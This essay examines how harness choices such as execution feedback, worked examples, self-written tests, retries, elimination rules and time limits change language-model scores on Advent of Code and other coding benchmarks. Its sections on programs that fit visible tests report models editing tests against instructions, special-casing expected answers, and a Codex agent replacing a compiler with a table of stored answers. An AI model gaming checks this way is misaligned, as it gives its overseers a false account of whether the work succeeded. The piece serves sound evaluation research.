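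The second test, *Gemini 2.5 Pro Performance on Advent of Code 2024 Puzzles*, used a stronger model and again covered many languages. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best in Python and nearly as well in many others, but had trouble with seven, including Haskell, OCaml and Zig. Zig's error messages give line numbers relative to the start of the function instead of the file, which jackpal thought made them hard for the model to interpret. Accurate execution feedback can therefore be of little use for locating a fault.

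In many languages, at least one puzzle needed the fifth turn, so jackpal thought more turns would probably have produced more solutions. jackpal saw no strong evidence that memorisation had helped but could not rule it out, because the model's training data ran to January 2025, after the event.

Gemini 2.5 Pro was not given the puzzle input, and the second parts of days 17 and 24 were among the puzzles it had trouble with. jackpal blamed the setup for both, writing that it "was not a fair test of the model's ability". That seems right, and jackpal deserves credit for saying so beside the results. Even if the model would have solved both parts with the input, its total would rise by only about four percentage points, or two parts out of 49. The omission matters more to anyone who uses those two failures as evidence that the model cannot reverse-engineer a program.

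### Comparisons with and without feedback

Controlled experiments on other programming problems give a better idea of what running code contributes. An early one, *What Makes Large Language Models Reason in (Multi-Turn) Code Generation?* (Zheng, Decugis and colleagues, 2024), used 165 problems from programming contests. Each problem came with public tests, which the harness could run during the attempt, and private tests for final marking. In every setup, the harness submitted only one program per problem.

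| Setup | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One program | 17.0% | 23.2% | 27.8% |
| Three fresh programs | 27.6% | 27.3% | 32.9% |
| Up to three programs, with failed tests sent back | 23.1% | 29.5% | 35.4% |
| The same, with prompts to reason first | 31.5% | 31.5% | 40.1% |

Feedback seems to have raised GPT-4o's score by about six points compared with a single program. Three fresh programs helped it more, so with the same number of programs, it scored 4.5 points lower with feedback, or about seven fewer problems solved. The two Llama models gained slightly from feedback. All three models did best when the prompts also asked them to reason.

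The harness also ran code for the fresh-programs row, testing all three programs on the public tests and using the results to choose which one to submit. GPT-4o gained 10.6 points this way without seeing any output. Running code can therefore raise a score by helping to select a program as well as by helping the model debug, and a setup described as "no feedback" may still use selection.

More detailed feedback did not always help. The researchers tried feedback ranging from only pass or fail to the values of variables inside the program, and found that detailed feedback could make a model's later programs too similar to its earlier ones.

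These models are old, but a stronger one behaved similarly in 2026. *InteractBench* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2026) collected 322 contest problems in which a program has to query a judging program to uncover hidden data. GPT-5.2 solved 70.5% with five programs written from scratch and 67.7% with five rounds of feedback and revision. The other four configurations tested this way also did slightly worse with feedback. Feedback was good at removing superficial errors. Programs that did not compile or broke the rules of the exchange fell from about 18% of GPT-5.2's failures in the first round to 5% in the fifth, but about six in ten failures were wrong answers throughout.

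InteractBench also measures the effect of missing data. On 150 of the problems, GPT-5.2's success rate rose from 51.1% to 76.7% when its program received the hidden data at the start, though the model still never saw the data. The result is about what a program needs to know while it runs, which is not the issue on day 17, because an Advent of Code program always has its input.

In both studies, the harness controlled what was run and when the results were reported. A model that controls these steps itself can inspect whatever it needs before submitting an answer. *Pencil Puzzle Bench* (Waugh, 2026) compared this approach with direct answers on logic puzzles such as sudoku. In the direct version, the model had to write a full list of moves in one reply. In the agentic version, it could make moves, reset the board and run a check that reported any broken rules.

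GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning effort solved 20.2% of 84 puzzles directly and 56.0% of the same puzzles as an agent. Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking (a mode where it reasons at length first) went from 28.6% to 33.3%. On the full set of 300 puzzles, the two models each solved about 27% directly, so the direct test alone would not have shown the large difference between them as agents. Without extended thinking, Claude Opus 4.6 solved none of 30 puzzles directly and 30% as an agent.

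None of these tools runs code, so the result is about checking and revising in general. The check is also much more informative than anything in Advent of Code, because it identifies the broken rule, while the puzzle website would only reject the final answer. Waugh did not equalise the budgets either, and an agentic attempt typically took 29 turns, with the longest taking 1,221. The samples were small, Waugh ran each puzzle only once, and technical failures make the numbers harder to interpret. At the highest effort, 35% of GPT-5.2's direct requests ended without any answer, apparently because the server cut them off after two or three hours. Many agentic runs also failed for technical reasons, so it is hard to tell which version was affected more.

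### How much of a contest rating comes from tools

Zheng, Cheng and colleagues tried to separate the effect of tools from the effect of repeated attempts. OpenAI had reported that o4-mini, with a terminal (a command line for running programs) and several attempts per problem, reached a rating of 2719 on Codeforces, a programming contest site. That rating would put it in roughly the top 0.1% of participants. In *LiveCodeBench Pro*, o4-mini-high, the same model at a higher reasoning effort, had no tools and one attempt per problem, and its rating was 2116, which is still in the top 1.5%.

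The researchers then gave o4-mini more attempts, still without tools. At medium effort, its rating rose from 1793 with one attempt to 2334 with ten. That is still nearly 400 points below OpenAI's figure, and they conjecture that tools account for most of the remaining gap.

The true share could be much smaller. At high effort the model started more than 300 points above its medium-effort rating, but cost kept the researchers from giving it more than three attempts. Ten attempts at high effort might have closed some of the gap. The researchers also note that some published ratings assume instant typing, which is worth 200 to 300 points. If OpenAI's rating did so, not much of the gap is left to attribute to the tools. Settling the question would take a single experiment run with and without a terminal, rather than a comparison between two organisations' tests.

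The paper is more convincing on how tools help. A model with a terminal can compile its program and try the sample inputs. o3-mini, which had no terminal, submitted many more programs that failed the problem's own samples than human contestants of similar rating. A model can also write a slow but simple program and compare its answers with the fast one's on many small cases. For the sledge puzzle, the slow program could try every way of cutting the list into trips of at most 100 and return the fewest trips. Its answer would differ from the faulty program's as soon as a random list included an exact 100 of the kind that triggers the bug. A model can also compute the answers to small cases and look for a pattern that suggests a method.

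### Coding agents on the 2025 puzzles

At the start of 2025, jackpal had to write a harness to test models on Advent of Code. By the end of the year, ordinary coding agents could run code and solve the puzzles from a short prompt that explained the rules. jackpal (2025) tried three of Google's coding agents on the 2025 event, with the puzzle data saved locally to limit the load on the website. All three solved every puzzle. Gemini CLI, a command-line agent, took 13 minutes from a single prompt. Antigravity took 32 minutes and Jules took 40, and both had to be prompted to continue. jackpal concluded that the event was "saturated" as a benchmark, meaning that scores could go no higher.

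ddobrin (2025), in *The Senior Engineer vs. The Speedster*, also chose minimal prompts for a trial of Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, and gave each model the puzzle and its data for all 12 days. A tester who withholds the input now would be testing something that few users would recognise, since an agent on a programmer's computer can normally open the file.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, completed all 12 days for Ronacher, but two other people had less success with it. In *Using Claude Code to solve Advent of Code 2025*, dineshgdk let it read the puzzles in a browser, test its programs and submit answers with no human help beyond a file of instructions. It solved 20 of the 22 parts it attempted, failing the second parts of days 9 and 12. The day 9 failure may have caused the day 12 failure, because the last star of the event has traditionally gone to anyone who holds all the others.

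An agent also got stuck on day 9 in a trial published by the software company Anaconda. The writer solved each puzzle alone and then gave it to Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.5, without guidance. Over the first six days, the writer averaged an hour per puzzle and the agent 90 seconds. On the second part of day 9, which asks for the largest rectangle that fits inside a shape, the agent's programs were all too slow. It apologised, stopped, and asked whether it should keep going. The writer had solved the puzzle with Shapely, a geometry library. An agent in a full environment can usually install such a library, but it has to think of doing so.

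The Anaconda writer recorded this as a defeat for the agent. jackpal told two agents to carry on after they had stopped, and recorded that they solved everything. Part of the difference between these results may therefore come from how the testers responded when an agent stopped, although the models and puzzles also differed and nobody controlled for that. With this much access, stopping early is one of the things that limits an agent's score.

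The 2026 event is still under way. Sigurdsson's remark that day 2 was too easy with AI suggests that little has changed, though an early puzzle is weak evidence about the later ones.

### Whether a score with tools measures the model

These agents' scores measure the model together with its harness and tools, so a sceptic may say they tell us little about the model. jackpal ran the same version of Gemini 3 Flash in Gemini CLI and in Antigravity, and it finished without encouragement in only one of them. Since the model was the same, the difference came from the harness or from chance.

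A model's success with tools doesn't show that the tools alone were responsible. In Pencil Puzzle Bench, GPT-5.2 with its reasoning switched off had the same tools as the highest-effort version but solved none of 30 puzzles. The model still has to choose how to use its tools and interpret the results.

How far tools undermine a test depends on what the test is for. *The Illusion of Thinking*, a 2025 paper by Shojaee and colleagues at Apple, tested reasoning models on puzzles such as Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of *n* disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, or 1,023 for ten disks, and the models had to write out every move. They failed completely on puzzles beyond a certain size. The researchers saw this as a limit on reasoning, partly because giving the models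 the correct procedure did not help.

Part of the dispute that followed was about faulty questions. As *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) notes, the test included versions of another puzzle, River Crossing, that have no solution. The Apple researchers answered that the models mostly failed River Crossing at a much smaller size, which needs only 11 moves. That is a fair reply about River Crossing, but it doesn't settle whether writing out a thousand moves is a good test of reasoning.

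Different tools take over different parts of this test. In *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025), Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek V3.1 moved one disk at a time with a tool that blocked illegal moves and returned the new position. The tool kept track of the disks, but the models still had to choose every move. With a code interpreter, they wouldn't have to do that either, because a program of a few lines can list all the moves. An interpreter therefore replaces the ability under test if the aim is to measure whether a model can carry out a long procedure without a slip, but writing the program is a perfectly good solution if the aim is to find out whether the model can solve the puzzle.

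Advent of Code is much closer to the second case. The website accepts an answer however the participant found it, and nearly everyone finds it by writing and running a program. A test without execution therefore differs from taking part in the event. It is still legitimate because it can show how well a model anticipates what its code will do, which matters when the code is expensive or dangerous to run.

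A low score without tools may also partly reflect an unfamiliar way of working, not only the model's ability. In *LiveCodeBench Pro*, o4-mini-high made unusually many compilation errors without a terminal. Zheng, Cheng and colleagues suggest that it may have learned to rely on a compiler during training, and so had little pressure to write flawless code the first time. They recommend that benchmarks report reasoning without tools separately from performance with them.

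The number of models can also differ. Google DeepMind (2025) explains that several Gemini agents each proposed solutions to a problem in a contest that September. The result came from a group of agents, so crediting it to a single attempt by Gemini would be a mistake.

So anyone reporting a score should also report what produced it. "Gemini 3 Flash in Gemini CLI, with the puzzle data in local files, solved all the 2025 puzzles from one prompt" describes a system, while "o4-mini-high solved 53.5% of medium-difficulty contest problems with one program each and no tools" describes a model under particular conditions. Both results are useful, but they aren't interchangeable.

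## Example test cases

Advent of Code puzzles normally come with at least one worked example, and a model's score can depend on how the tester allows that example to be used. The example can clarify the rule before the model writes any code, and the model can check its program against it before submitting an answer. A harness can also use the example to filter a large batch of programs. A setup that allows one of these uses may not allow the others.

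### Three uses of an example

In the sledge puzzle, the sledge holds a total weight of 100, and a reader might wonder whether a load of exactly 100 is allowed. The example shows that it is, because its answer for parcels weighing 60, 40 and 80 is 2 trips, which is only possible if the first two travel together. A model can learn this from the text without running any code.

To check a program, the model or someone else has to run it on the example and compare its output with the expected answer. If the expected answer is 2 and the program prints 3, the program has a bug for the model to repair. Filtering uses the same comparison without any repair. The harness might run a hundred programs on the example and discard those that don't print 2.

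A model that has the example in its prompt may still not test its program against it. In *ChatGPT does Advent of Code 2023*, GPT-4 had the examples but never checked a program against them, even in SnapDragon's more successful attempts. Wastl's advice to try the examples and then build further cases is on the event's *About* page, not in the puzzles. A tester can add this advice to the prompt, or have the harness run the example after every attempt and send the result back to the model.

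"The model had the examples" could describe any of these setups. If the example appears only in the puzzle text, the test partly measures whether the model thinks to check its work. When the harness runs the check, the test measures only how the model uses the result.

### What a passed example shows

A correct program always passes an official example, so a failure shows that something is wrong. A pass is weaker evidence, because a faulty program can also print the right answer. Suppose the sledge puzzle's example had been 60, 40, 30 and 80. The correct program puts the first two parcels on one trip and the other two on separate trips, which makes 3. The program with `>=` sends the 60 alone, then the 40 with the 30, then the 80, and also prints 3. The load of exactly 100 triggers the bug and adds a trip, but the 30 then no longer needs its own trip, so the total is the same. Removing the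 30 from the example would expose the bug, because the right answer would be 2 and the faulty program would still print 3.

How much a pass should raise our confidence depends on how many wrong programs also pass. If a share *p* of programs is correct and a share *q* of the wrong ones pass the example, then

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{p}{p + (1-p)\,q}$$

Suppose half of a model's programs are correct and 30% of the wrong ones pass the example test. Out of 100 programs, 50 correct ones and 15 wrong ones pass, so a program that passes has a 50/65 chance of being correct, or about 77%. If only 10% of programs are correct on a harder puzzle and 30% of the wrong ones still pass, that chance is only about 27%.

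*q* depends partly on the example's answer. A faulty program can easily print 2 or 3 by accident, but is much less likely to print 186276, the example answer on day 1 of 2026. A second example helps if it catches different mistakes. If it let through 30% of the wrong programs that passed the first, the 77% would rise to about 92%. But a second example won't help catch the sledge bug if no load in either example comes to exactly 100.

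This is why Wastl's second piece of advice, to build more test cases, matters. It is harder to carry out because the person or model has to work out the right answers without help.

### Adding examples to a prompt

Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *Do Code Language Models Follow Tests?*, measured how much examples help a model write a program in the first place. They gave five open models the same problems with no examples, with example inputs only, with correct inputs and outputs, and with wrong outputs. The models could not run code, and the marking excluded the inputs they had seen. These are the results for Qwen3.8-27B, one of the two strongest models:

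| Prompt | MBPP+ (short Python problems) | LiveCodeBench (contest problems) |
|---|---|---|
| Description only | 70.9% | 53.1% |
| With example inputs | 74.5% | 52.6% |
| With inputs and correct outputs | 79.5% | 54.1% |
| With inputs and wrong outputs | 47.4% | 43.4% |

All five models gained between 7 and 10 points from correct examples on MBPP+, but none clearly gained on LiveCodeBench. This is probably because MBPP descriptions are often a single sentence that leaves details open, while LiveCodeBench's contest problems spell out the rules. Advent of Code puzzles also explain their rules at length, so an example that the model can read but not run its code on may add little on most days. It should help more when a puzzle's wording is ambiguous.

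Even then, the model may not pick up the rule. The researchers wrote 20 kinds of ambiguous task, such as "remove duplicates from a list", which could mean keeping the original order or sorting the result. They changed only the example outputs and checked whether the model's program changed to match. Qwen3.8-27B followed both rules every time when the prompt stated them in words. When it had to infer them from three examples, it got both right in only 65.8% of cases, and the weakest two models in 11.1%. The models ran with extended reasoning switched off, so these scores probably understate what the newer ones can do. Still, the results show that a model can fail to follow an example even when it is able to write the program.

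An example that is good for checking programs may not be good for explaining the task. Liang and colleagues compared sets of three tests that caught 92.3% of faulty programs with sets that caught 62.0%. When they put the tests in the prompt, the better sets changed the models' scores by between −0.6 and +1.1 points, changes that could easily be due to chance.

*Artificial or Just Artful?* (Ben Sghaier, Delcourt and Sahraoui, 2025) reported much larger gains on 148 hard tasks from BigCodeBench, a set of practical programming problems. Microsoft's Phi-4 solved 23.6% from the description alone, 42.6% when also given about half of the tests, and 54.7% when given all of them. But the same tests determined the score, so the gain mixes a better understanding of the task with code written to fit those tests, and the study can't separate the two.

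The most useful result for testers came from a prompt that showed all the tests but told the model not to use them. Phi-4 scored 56.8%, and the other four models also kept their gains. Ben Sghaier and colleagues conclude that models override the prohibition. That may be right, although it is unclear how any reader could ignore what the tests clarify after reading them. Either way, a tester who wants to know how a model does without examples has to delete them from the puzzle text.

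### Filtering many programs

Filtering became well known through AlphaCode, DeepMind's system for programming contests. The system wrote up to a million programs per problem, ran them on the examples in the problem statement, and discarded those that failed. According to *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022), fewer than 1% passed. That still left thousands of programs for a typical problem, many of them wrong, so AlphaCode grouped the remaining programs into clusters and chose its submissions from those. Without filtering and clustering, writing more programs did not raise the share of problems it solved.

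The formula above shows how a filter can remove most wrong programs and still be insufficient. Suppose 1,000 of a million programs are correct and 0.5% of the wrong ones pass the examples. About 6,000 programs survive, and the share that are correct rises from one in a thousand to about one in six. A random pick from the survivors would still usually be wrong.

In 2024, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, used the same approach with GPT-4o on ARC-AGI puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to infer the rule that turns one grid in a pair into the other. GPT-4o wrote many Python programs for each puzzle, and the harness selected among them by checking which ones reproduced the example pairs. This method solved 26% of a public test set with 128 programs per puzzle, and an updated version solved 36% with about 256. It suits ARC-AGI because a wrong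 program is unlikely to reproduce several whole grids by accident, whereas an Advent of Code example may offer only one small number to match.

Readers of Redwood's post disagreed about what the result showed. The original version had generated thousands of programs per puzzle, which one reader called less "reasoning" and more luck. A reply pointed out that programs drawn at random would never do this well. This seems right, since a filter can only select a correct program if the model has written one. The score shows that GPT-4o often wrote a correct program somewhere in a few hundred attempts, but not that it could have recognised that program without the harness.

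### Tests that the model writes itself

When the official examples miss a bug, a model can write its own tests. CodeT, a method from 2023, had a model write many programs and tests for the same problem, then looked for programs and tests that agreed with each other. This can work when the mistakes in the programs differ from the mistakes in the tests. But if the model has misread the puzzle, its programs and tests may agree on a wrong answer.

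*Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests for Code Generation* (Chen, Tao and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can debug their programs with tests they wrote themselves. Each of four models wrote a program and ten tests for every problem. A harness ran the program on the tests and sent the model the details of any failure. The researchers compared this with sending back results from true tests. The table gives scores on HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with many more hidden tests, after up to two rounds of repair.

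| Model | First program | Repair with true tests | Repair with its own tests | Own test sets with no wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 92.1% | 85.4% | 59.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 89.0% | 94.5% | 79.3% | 56.7% |
| Llama 3 70B | 73.8% | 81.7% | 67.1% | 49.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 81.7% | 84.1% | 75.6% | 44.5% |

All four models improved with true tests and got worse with tests they wrote themselves. The models' tests had the right answers in 85–90% of cases, but one wrong answer among ten is enough to make a correct program fail. The model then had to work out whether the program or the test was wrong, and it often changed a correct program.

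The damage depends on how many of the first programs are correct. Suppose a model's tests wrongly reject 40% of correct programs. If 90 out of 100 programs are correct, the tests reject 36 of them and at most 10 wrong ones, so most of the bug reports are false. If only 46 are correct, the tests reject about 18 of them and up to 54 wrong ones, so most of the reports can be true. The results roughly fit this pattern. On LiveCodeBench, GPT-4o's own tests raised its score from 46.0% to 48.0%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's tests lowered its score from 55.8% to 49.3%.

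The researchers also tried showing the models the values of variables as the program ran, without any expected answer. The gains were smaller but safer. On LiveCodeBench, GPT-4o rose from 46.0% to 47.6%, and none of the four models ended below its starting score. For the sledge program, a model would see that `load` was 60 when a new trip began, instead of a claim that the answer should be 2. The recorded value is always accurate, but the expected answer may be wrong if a model wrote the test.

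Asking the model twice does not reliably remove bad tests. *CODESIM* (2025) found that more official examples improved its system's results, so it asked the model to write five extra ones per problem. It made the request twice and kept only the tests that appeared in both replies. With ChatGPT, accuracy fell from 86% to 78%, perhaps because both replies reflected the same misunderstandings.

The hard part of writing a test case is working out the expected answer. *Coding Triangle* (2025) found that models write significantly more accurate tests when they are given a correct solution, especially for hard problems, but a model that is still solving the puzzle doesn't have one. *How Many Code and Test Cases Are Enough?* (2025) describes two ways to get expected answers without one. The first is to run several candidate programs and take the most common output. The second is to use the output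 of a slow but simple program, like the one the previous section suggested for the sledge puzzle. The second method suits Advent of Code well, because the obvious program is often easy to write and fails only when the real input is too long.

Unreliable tests can still be useful. *REAgent* (2026) had models write tests for real software bugs and counted a test script as correct only if it reproduced the bug and then passed with the official fix. Only 13% of scripts met this standard when the model simply wrote them, and 23–46% did with the paper's more elaborate method. The tests still improved the repairs.

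Stronger agents seem to depend less on writing tests. In *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) studied 5,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 74.4% of tasks and wrote new test files in 83.6%, while GPT-5.2 solved 71.8% and wrote them in only 2.4%. When the researchers told GPT-5.2 to write tests, it did so in nearly every task but still solved 359 of the 500, with 27 newly solved and 27 newly failed. When they told Kimi K2 Thinking not to write test files, it solved 13 fewer tasks, a difference that could be chance, and read about half as many tokens.

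Every agent could still run the project's existing tests or try a line of code at the command line, so this result doesn't show that checking is useless. The files were also only partly tests. Claude Opus 4.5's files contained about 20 statements per task that printed a value and about 5 that checked one. Much of what the researchers counted as testing was closer to the debug output that the 2023 tester had asked GPT-4 for.

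### Programs that fit the visible tests

A model can look worse than it is if it doesn't use the examples or writes bad ones, but visible tests can also make it look better than it is. The crudest way is *special-casing*, where the program detects a test's input and returns the expected answer without solving the problem. For example, a sledge program could print 2 whenever the list is 60, 40 and 80, which would pass the example but be useless for any other list.

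*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured how often models do this and similar things. It changed the tests of existing benchmarks to contradict the task description, for instance by expecting 5 where the right answer was 4. No honest solution can pass such a test, so every pass counts as cheating. With a single expected value changed per task, GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks but 2.9% of the LiveCodeBench ones. Some models mostly edited the tests, against instructions, and others mostly special-cased them.

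The cheating rate depended heavily on the prompt. On LiveCodeBench tasks with two contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated up to 92% of the time under looser prompts, but 1% of the time when the prompt told it to stop and explain any test that was inconsistent with the description. The wording did not significantly affect how well models solved the original tasks. "Cheating" is a harsh word for some of these cases, because the loosest prompt told the model both to follow the description and to pass all the tests, which was impossible.

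Hiding the tests reduced cheating to nearly zero but also lowered the models' scores on the original SWE-bench tasks, because it removed a legitimate source of help. Giving models read-only access to the tests restored the scores and prevented models from editing the tests, but did not stop special-casing.

The exact rates on SWE-bench are uncertain. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) reused the benchmark but dropped 54 of the 348 tasks with one changed value and 66 of the 348 with contradictory tests, because their altered test files were broken.

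Special-casing is most harmful when the harness also uses the visible tests to choose a program. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth et al., 2026) gave coding agents large projects with visible tests and scored the results on hidden tests. In one run, OpenAI's Codex agent first wrote a real C compiler, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. It later produced a 2,900-line table of stored answers to the visible tests, which passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The harness kept the table because it scored higher on the visible tests.

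Such deliberate tricks were rare in the study. More often, an agent built features that worked individually but failed in combination. One database program passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues call the whole difference between visible and hidden scores a "reward hacking gap". But much of it comes from ordinary bugs that the visible tests were too simple to catch, just as an unlucky example can fail to reveal the sledge bug.

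Advent of Code protects well against special-casing the example, because the star depends on a different and much longer input. A program that hard-codes the example's answer will fail on that input. Hard-coding would only make the example useless for checking the program and waste an attempt.

### Weak hidden tests

Hidden tests can also be too weak. Chen, Tao and colleagues scored the same programs on the original MBPP tests and on MBPP+, which has 35 times as many tests. GPT-4o's score fell from 91.5% to 76.5%. Only about a third of the GPT-4o programs that failed MBPP+ had also failed the original tests.

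*AetherCode* (2025), a benchmark of 456 problems from leading programming contests, treats a set of tests as a classifier that has to separate correct programs from incorrect ones. It reports the share of correct programs that pass and the share of incorrect programs that fail. Its developers collected more than 30,000 human solutions, and 67 experienced contestants wrote tests aimed at the incorrect ones until both rates reached 100%. That is a high standard, but it applies only to the collected solutions, and models may make mistakes that none of those solutions contain.

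An Advent of Code answer tests a program on only one case, but the input is long, so a faulty program has many chances to go wrong. A real sledge input with thousands of parcels would almost certainly include a load of exactly 100 that changed the total. Rare conditions can still be missing from a particular input, as in Ronacher's packing puzzle. To check whether a program is correct in general, a tester can run it on several inputs, from other participants or a generator, and compare its answers with those of a trusted solution.

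## Retries, time limits and elimination rules

When a model gets a part wrong, the tester can allow another try, count one failure and move on, or drop the model from the rest of the test. jerpint allowed models a single script per puzzle, the tester on The Motte allowed three failures, and jackpal allowed Gemini five turns. If there is a time limit, a model that runs out of time scores zero even if it is close to the right answer.

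### The arithmetic of retries and elimination

Suppose a test has ten parts and a model has a 95% chance of solving each one. It solves 9.5 parts on average and has a 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, chance of solving all ten. If the model gets one retry per part, as good as the first try and independent of it, the chance of failing a part drops to 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, and the model solves all ten about 98% of the time. The retries add only about half a part to the average, but a tester who counts how many models solve all ten parts will see a large improvement.

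Elimination lowers the average instead. If the first failure ends the test, the model solves part *k* only if it also solved every part before it, which has a chance of *p*ᵏ. Over *n* parts, the average number solved is

$$p + p^2 + \dots + p^n = \frac{p\,(1-p^n)}{1-p}$$

With *p* = 0.95 and *n* = 10, this gives 7.6 parts instead of 9.5.

| Rule | Chance of solving all ten | Average parts solved |
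|---|---|---|
| One try, no elimination | 60% | 9.50 |
| One try, elimination | 60% | 7.62 |
| One retry, no elimination | 98% | 9.98 |
| One retry, elimination | 98% | 9.86 |

Elimination also widens the gaps between models. A model with a 90% chance of solving each part averages 9.0 parts without elimination and 5.9 with it, so its distance from the 95% model grows from 0.5 to 1.8 parts. But the variation due to luck grows even more. The standard deviation of the 95% model's score across runs rises from 0.7 to 3.4 parts, so a ranking based on elimination is less reliable despite the larger gaps.

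The order of the puzzles also affects the score under an elimination rule. A model loses all ten points if it fails the first part but only one if it fails the last. Advent of Code has a mild version of this rule, because solvers can't see the second part of a puzzle until they solve the first.

These figures assume that a retry is independent of the first try. If the model's failures all come from puzzles it misreads every time, a retry adds nothing. Retries can also give a model extra time. If it keeps its files between tries, two three-minute tries are close to one six-minute try.

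### Ten models in twelve programming languages

In late February 2026, a programmer tested ten models on days 1 to 5 of the 2025 event, which have ten parts, and repeated the test in twelve programming languages. The programmer published the results on a personal blog written with AI assistance. The models ran as agents in pi, a command-line harness. Each worked in its own directory with the puzzle text, the example and the real input, and had to write its answer to a file. The programmer switched off extended reasoning and gave each solution five seconds to run.

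In Python, all ten models solved every part on the first try. The same puzzles were much harder for them in ReScript, a little-used language that compiles to JavaScript. ReScript's ordinary whole numbers stop at about two billion, but several of the answers have 11 to 15 digits. A program that ignores this limit *overflows* and produces a wrong number. The programmer ran the ReScript test three times:

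| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time limit | 3 minutes per try | 5 minutes per try | 15 minutes per part |
| Help in the prompt | None | A warning about overflow | A 150-line guide to the language |
| Models that finished | 1 | 2 | 7 |

The programmer credits the guide with most of the rise from 2 finishers to 7, but the retry rule also changed. In run 2, a model had up to three tries at the first part of each day and only one at the second. In run 3, it had up to three tries at both parts, although the write-up describes the rule as the same. Three of the seven finishers (Claude Haiku 4.5, Kimi K2.5 and MiniMax-M2.5) got the second part of day 1 wrong on their first try, which would have eliminated them in run 2. When the programmer later rescored the tests by first tries only, the number of finishers fell from 7 to 4.

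The second part of day 1 eliminated more models than any other, so an effect of the guide should be visible there. But half the models solved it on the first try in both runs, four of eight in run 2 and five of ten in run 3. The guide probably helped elsewhere. All ten models solved the first part of day 1 on the first try in run 3, compared with eight in run 2, though the longer time limit may have contributed. Qwen3.5 Plus's code had overflowed on the last part of run 2, and in run 3 the model used a larger number type from the start.

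The three models that needed a retry on day 1 and went on to finish solved the remaining eight parts without another retry. If one wrong answer had eliminated a model, each of the three would have scored one out of ten.

Chance also played a role. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the only model to finish run 1. In run 2, with a warning and more time, it gave a wrong answer on the second part of day 1 after 46 seconds and was eliminated. Kimi K2.5 failed that same part in run 1 but solved it in run 2. The programmer thought the extra time had made the difference, but Kimi's failure in run 1 was a wrong answer, and its solution in run 2 took 92 seconds, which was within run 1's limit.

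The time limits also seem to have been loosely enforced. The rule allowed five minutes, but MiniMax-M2.5 spent 1,404 seconds (about 23 minutes) on the first part of run 2, and the results still list this as a first-try success. To isolate the effect of the guide, the programmer would have had to repeat run 2 several times, with and without it.

### How 120 points became 93

Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both solved all 120 parts on the first try across the twelve languages, using run 3 as the ReScript result. On February 28, the programmer repeated the series with stricter rules. Each model had one try and 120 seconds per part, had no guide to any language, and was eliminated from a language after its first failure. Opus scored 93 and Sonnet scored 91.

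| Points lost | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| ReScript, timeout on the first part | 10 | 10 |
| F#, timeout on the first part | 10 | 10 |
| One wrong answer | 7 (Clojure, day 2, part 2) | 9 (Racket, day 1, part 2) |
| Final score | 93 | 91 |

Opus failed 3 of the 96 parts it attempted. It lost another 24 points on parts it was never given. Sonnet also failed 3 parts, and it ranks below Opus only because its wrong answer came two parts earlier.

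The programmer blames the timeouts on the lack of language help. This is plausible for ReScript, but it doesn't fit F#. In the earlier F# test, which also had no guide or template, Opus solved the first part in 27 seconds and Sonnet in 17. Even in ReScript, Opus needed only 52 seconds for that part in run 2, before the guide existed. The 120-second limit was generally long enough for Opus, whose slowest part in the first series took about 85 seconds.

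A temporary fault seems more likely. All three Claude models timed out on the first part in both ReScript and F#, while three models from other companies solved all of F#. The two languages ran one after the other, and in the next language, Rust, all three Claude models got full marks. A slow connection to Anthropic's servers or a usage limit on the programmer's account would explain this pattern, though the blog gives no evidence of either. If something like this happened, 20 of the 27 points that Opus lost had nothing to do with its ability to solve the puzzles.

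The strict rules penalized slower models more. In the first series, which allowed retries, MiniMax-M2.5 had finished eleven of the twelve languages, though it once took 18 minutes on a single part. Under the strict rules it scored 9 out of 120. That score is useful if an answer is needed within two minutes, but it would badly mislead anyone who can leave the model running.

Elimination also magnifies the effect of the tester's own mistakes. In the Haskell part of the strict run, two AI reviewers read each program, and an objection from either could eliminate a model. One reviewer mistook leftover files from earlier days for the solution, which eliminated three models that had solved the right puzzle. The three models lost up to 17 points in total. Without these errors, Qwen3.5 Plus might have scored 71 instead of 66 and tied for third place.

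The rankings deserve little weight because the programmer ran each test only once, and two accounts of the first ReScript run differ on whether Sonnet was eliminated on day 1 or day 5. The tests are more useful for showing how a few failures can lead to a large loss of points.

### Failures caused by the test machines

A shortage of memory can have the same effect as a shortage of time. In *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026), Anthropic ran the same Claude model in the same harness on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, and changed only the computing resources. The strictest setting stopped a task as soon as it exceeded its recommended memory, while the loosest had no cap. From the strictest setting to the loosest, the score rose by 6 percentage points and infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% to 0.5%.

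Fewer crashes explain only part of the rise in score. Raising the cap to three times the recommended resources cut errors to 2.1%, but the score hardly changed because most of the tasks that had crashed would have failed anyway. Above that level, the score rose by almost 4 points while errors fell by only 1.6 points. The extra memory allowed solutions that the stricter settings had ruled out. In a task that required fitting a statistical model, some coding models began by installing several large Python libraries, which worked with plenty of memory but crashed with little. A coding model that wrote the mathematics from scratch could succeed in both cases.

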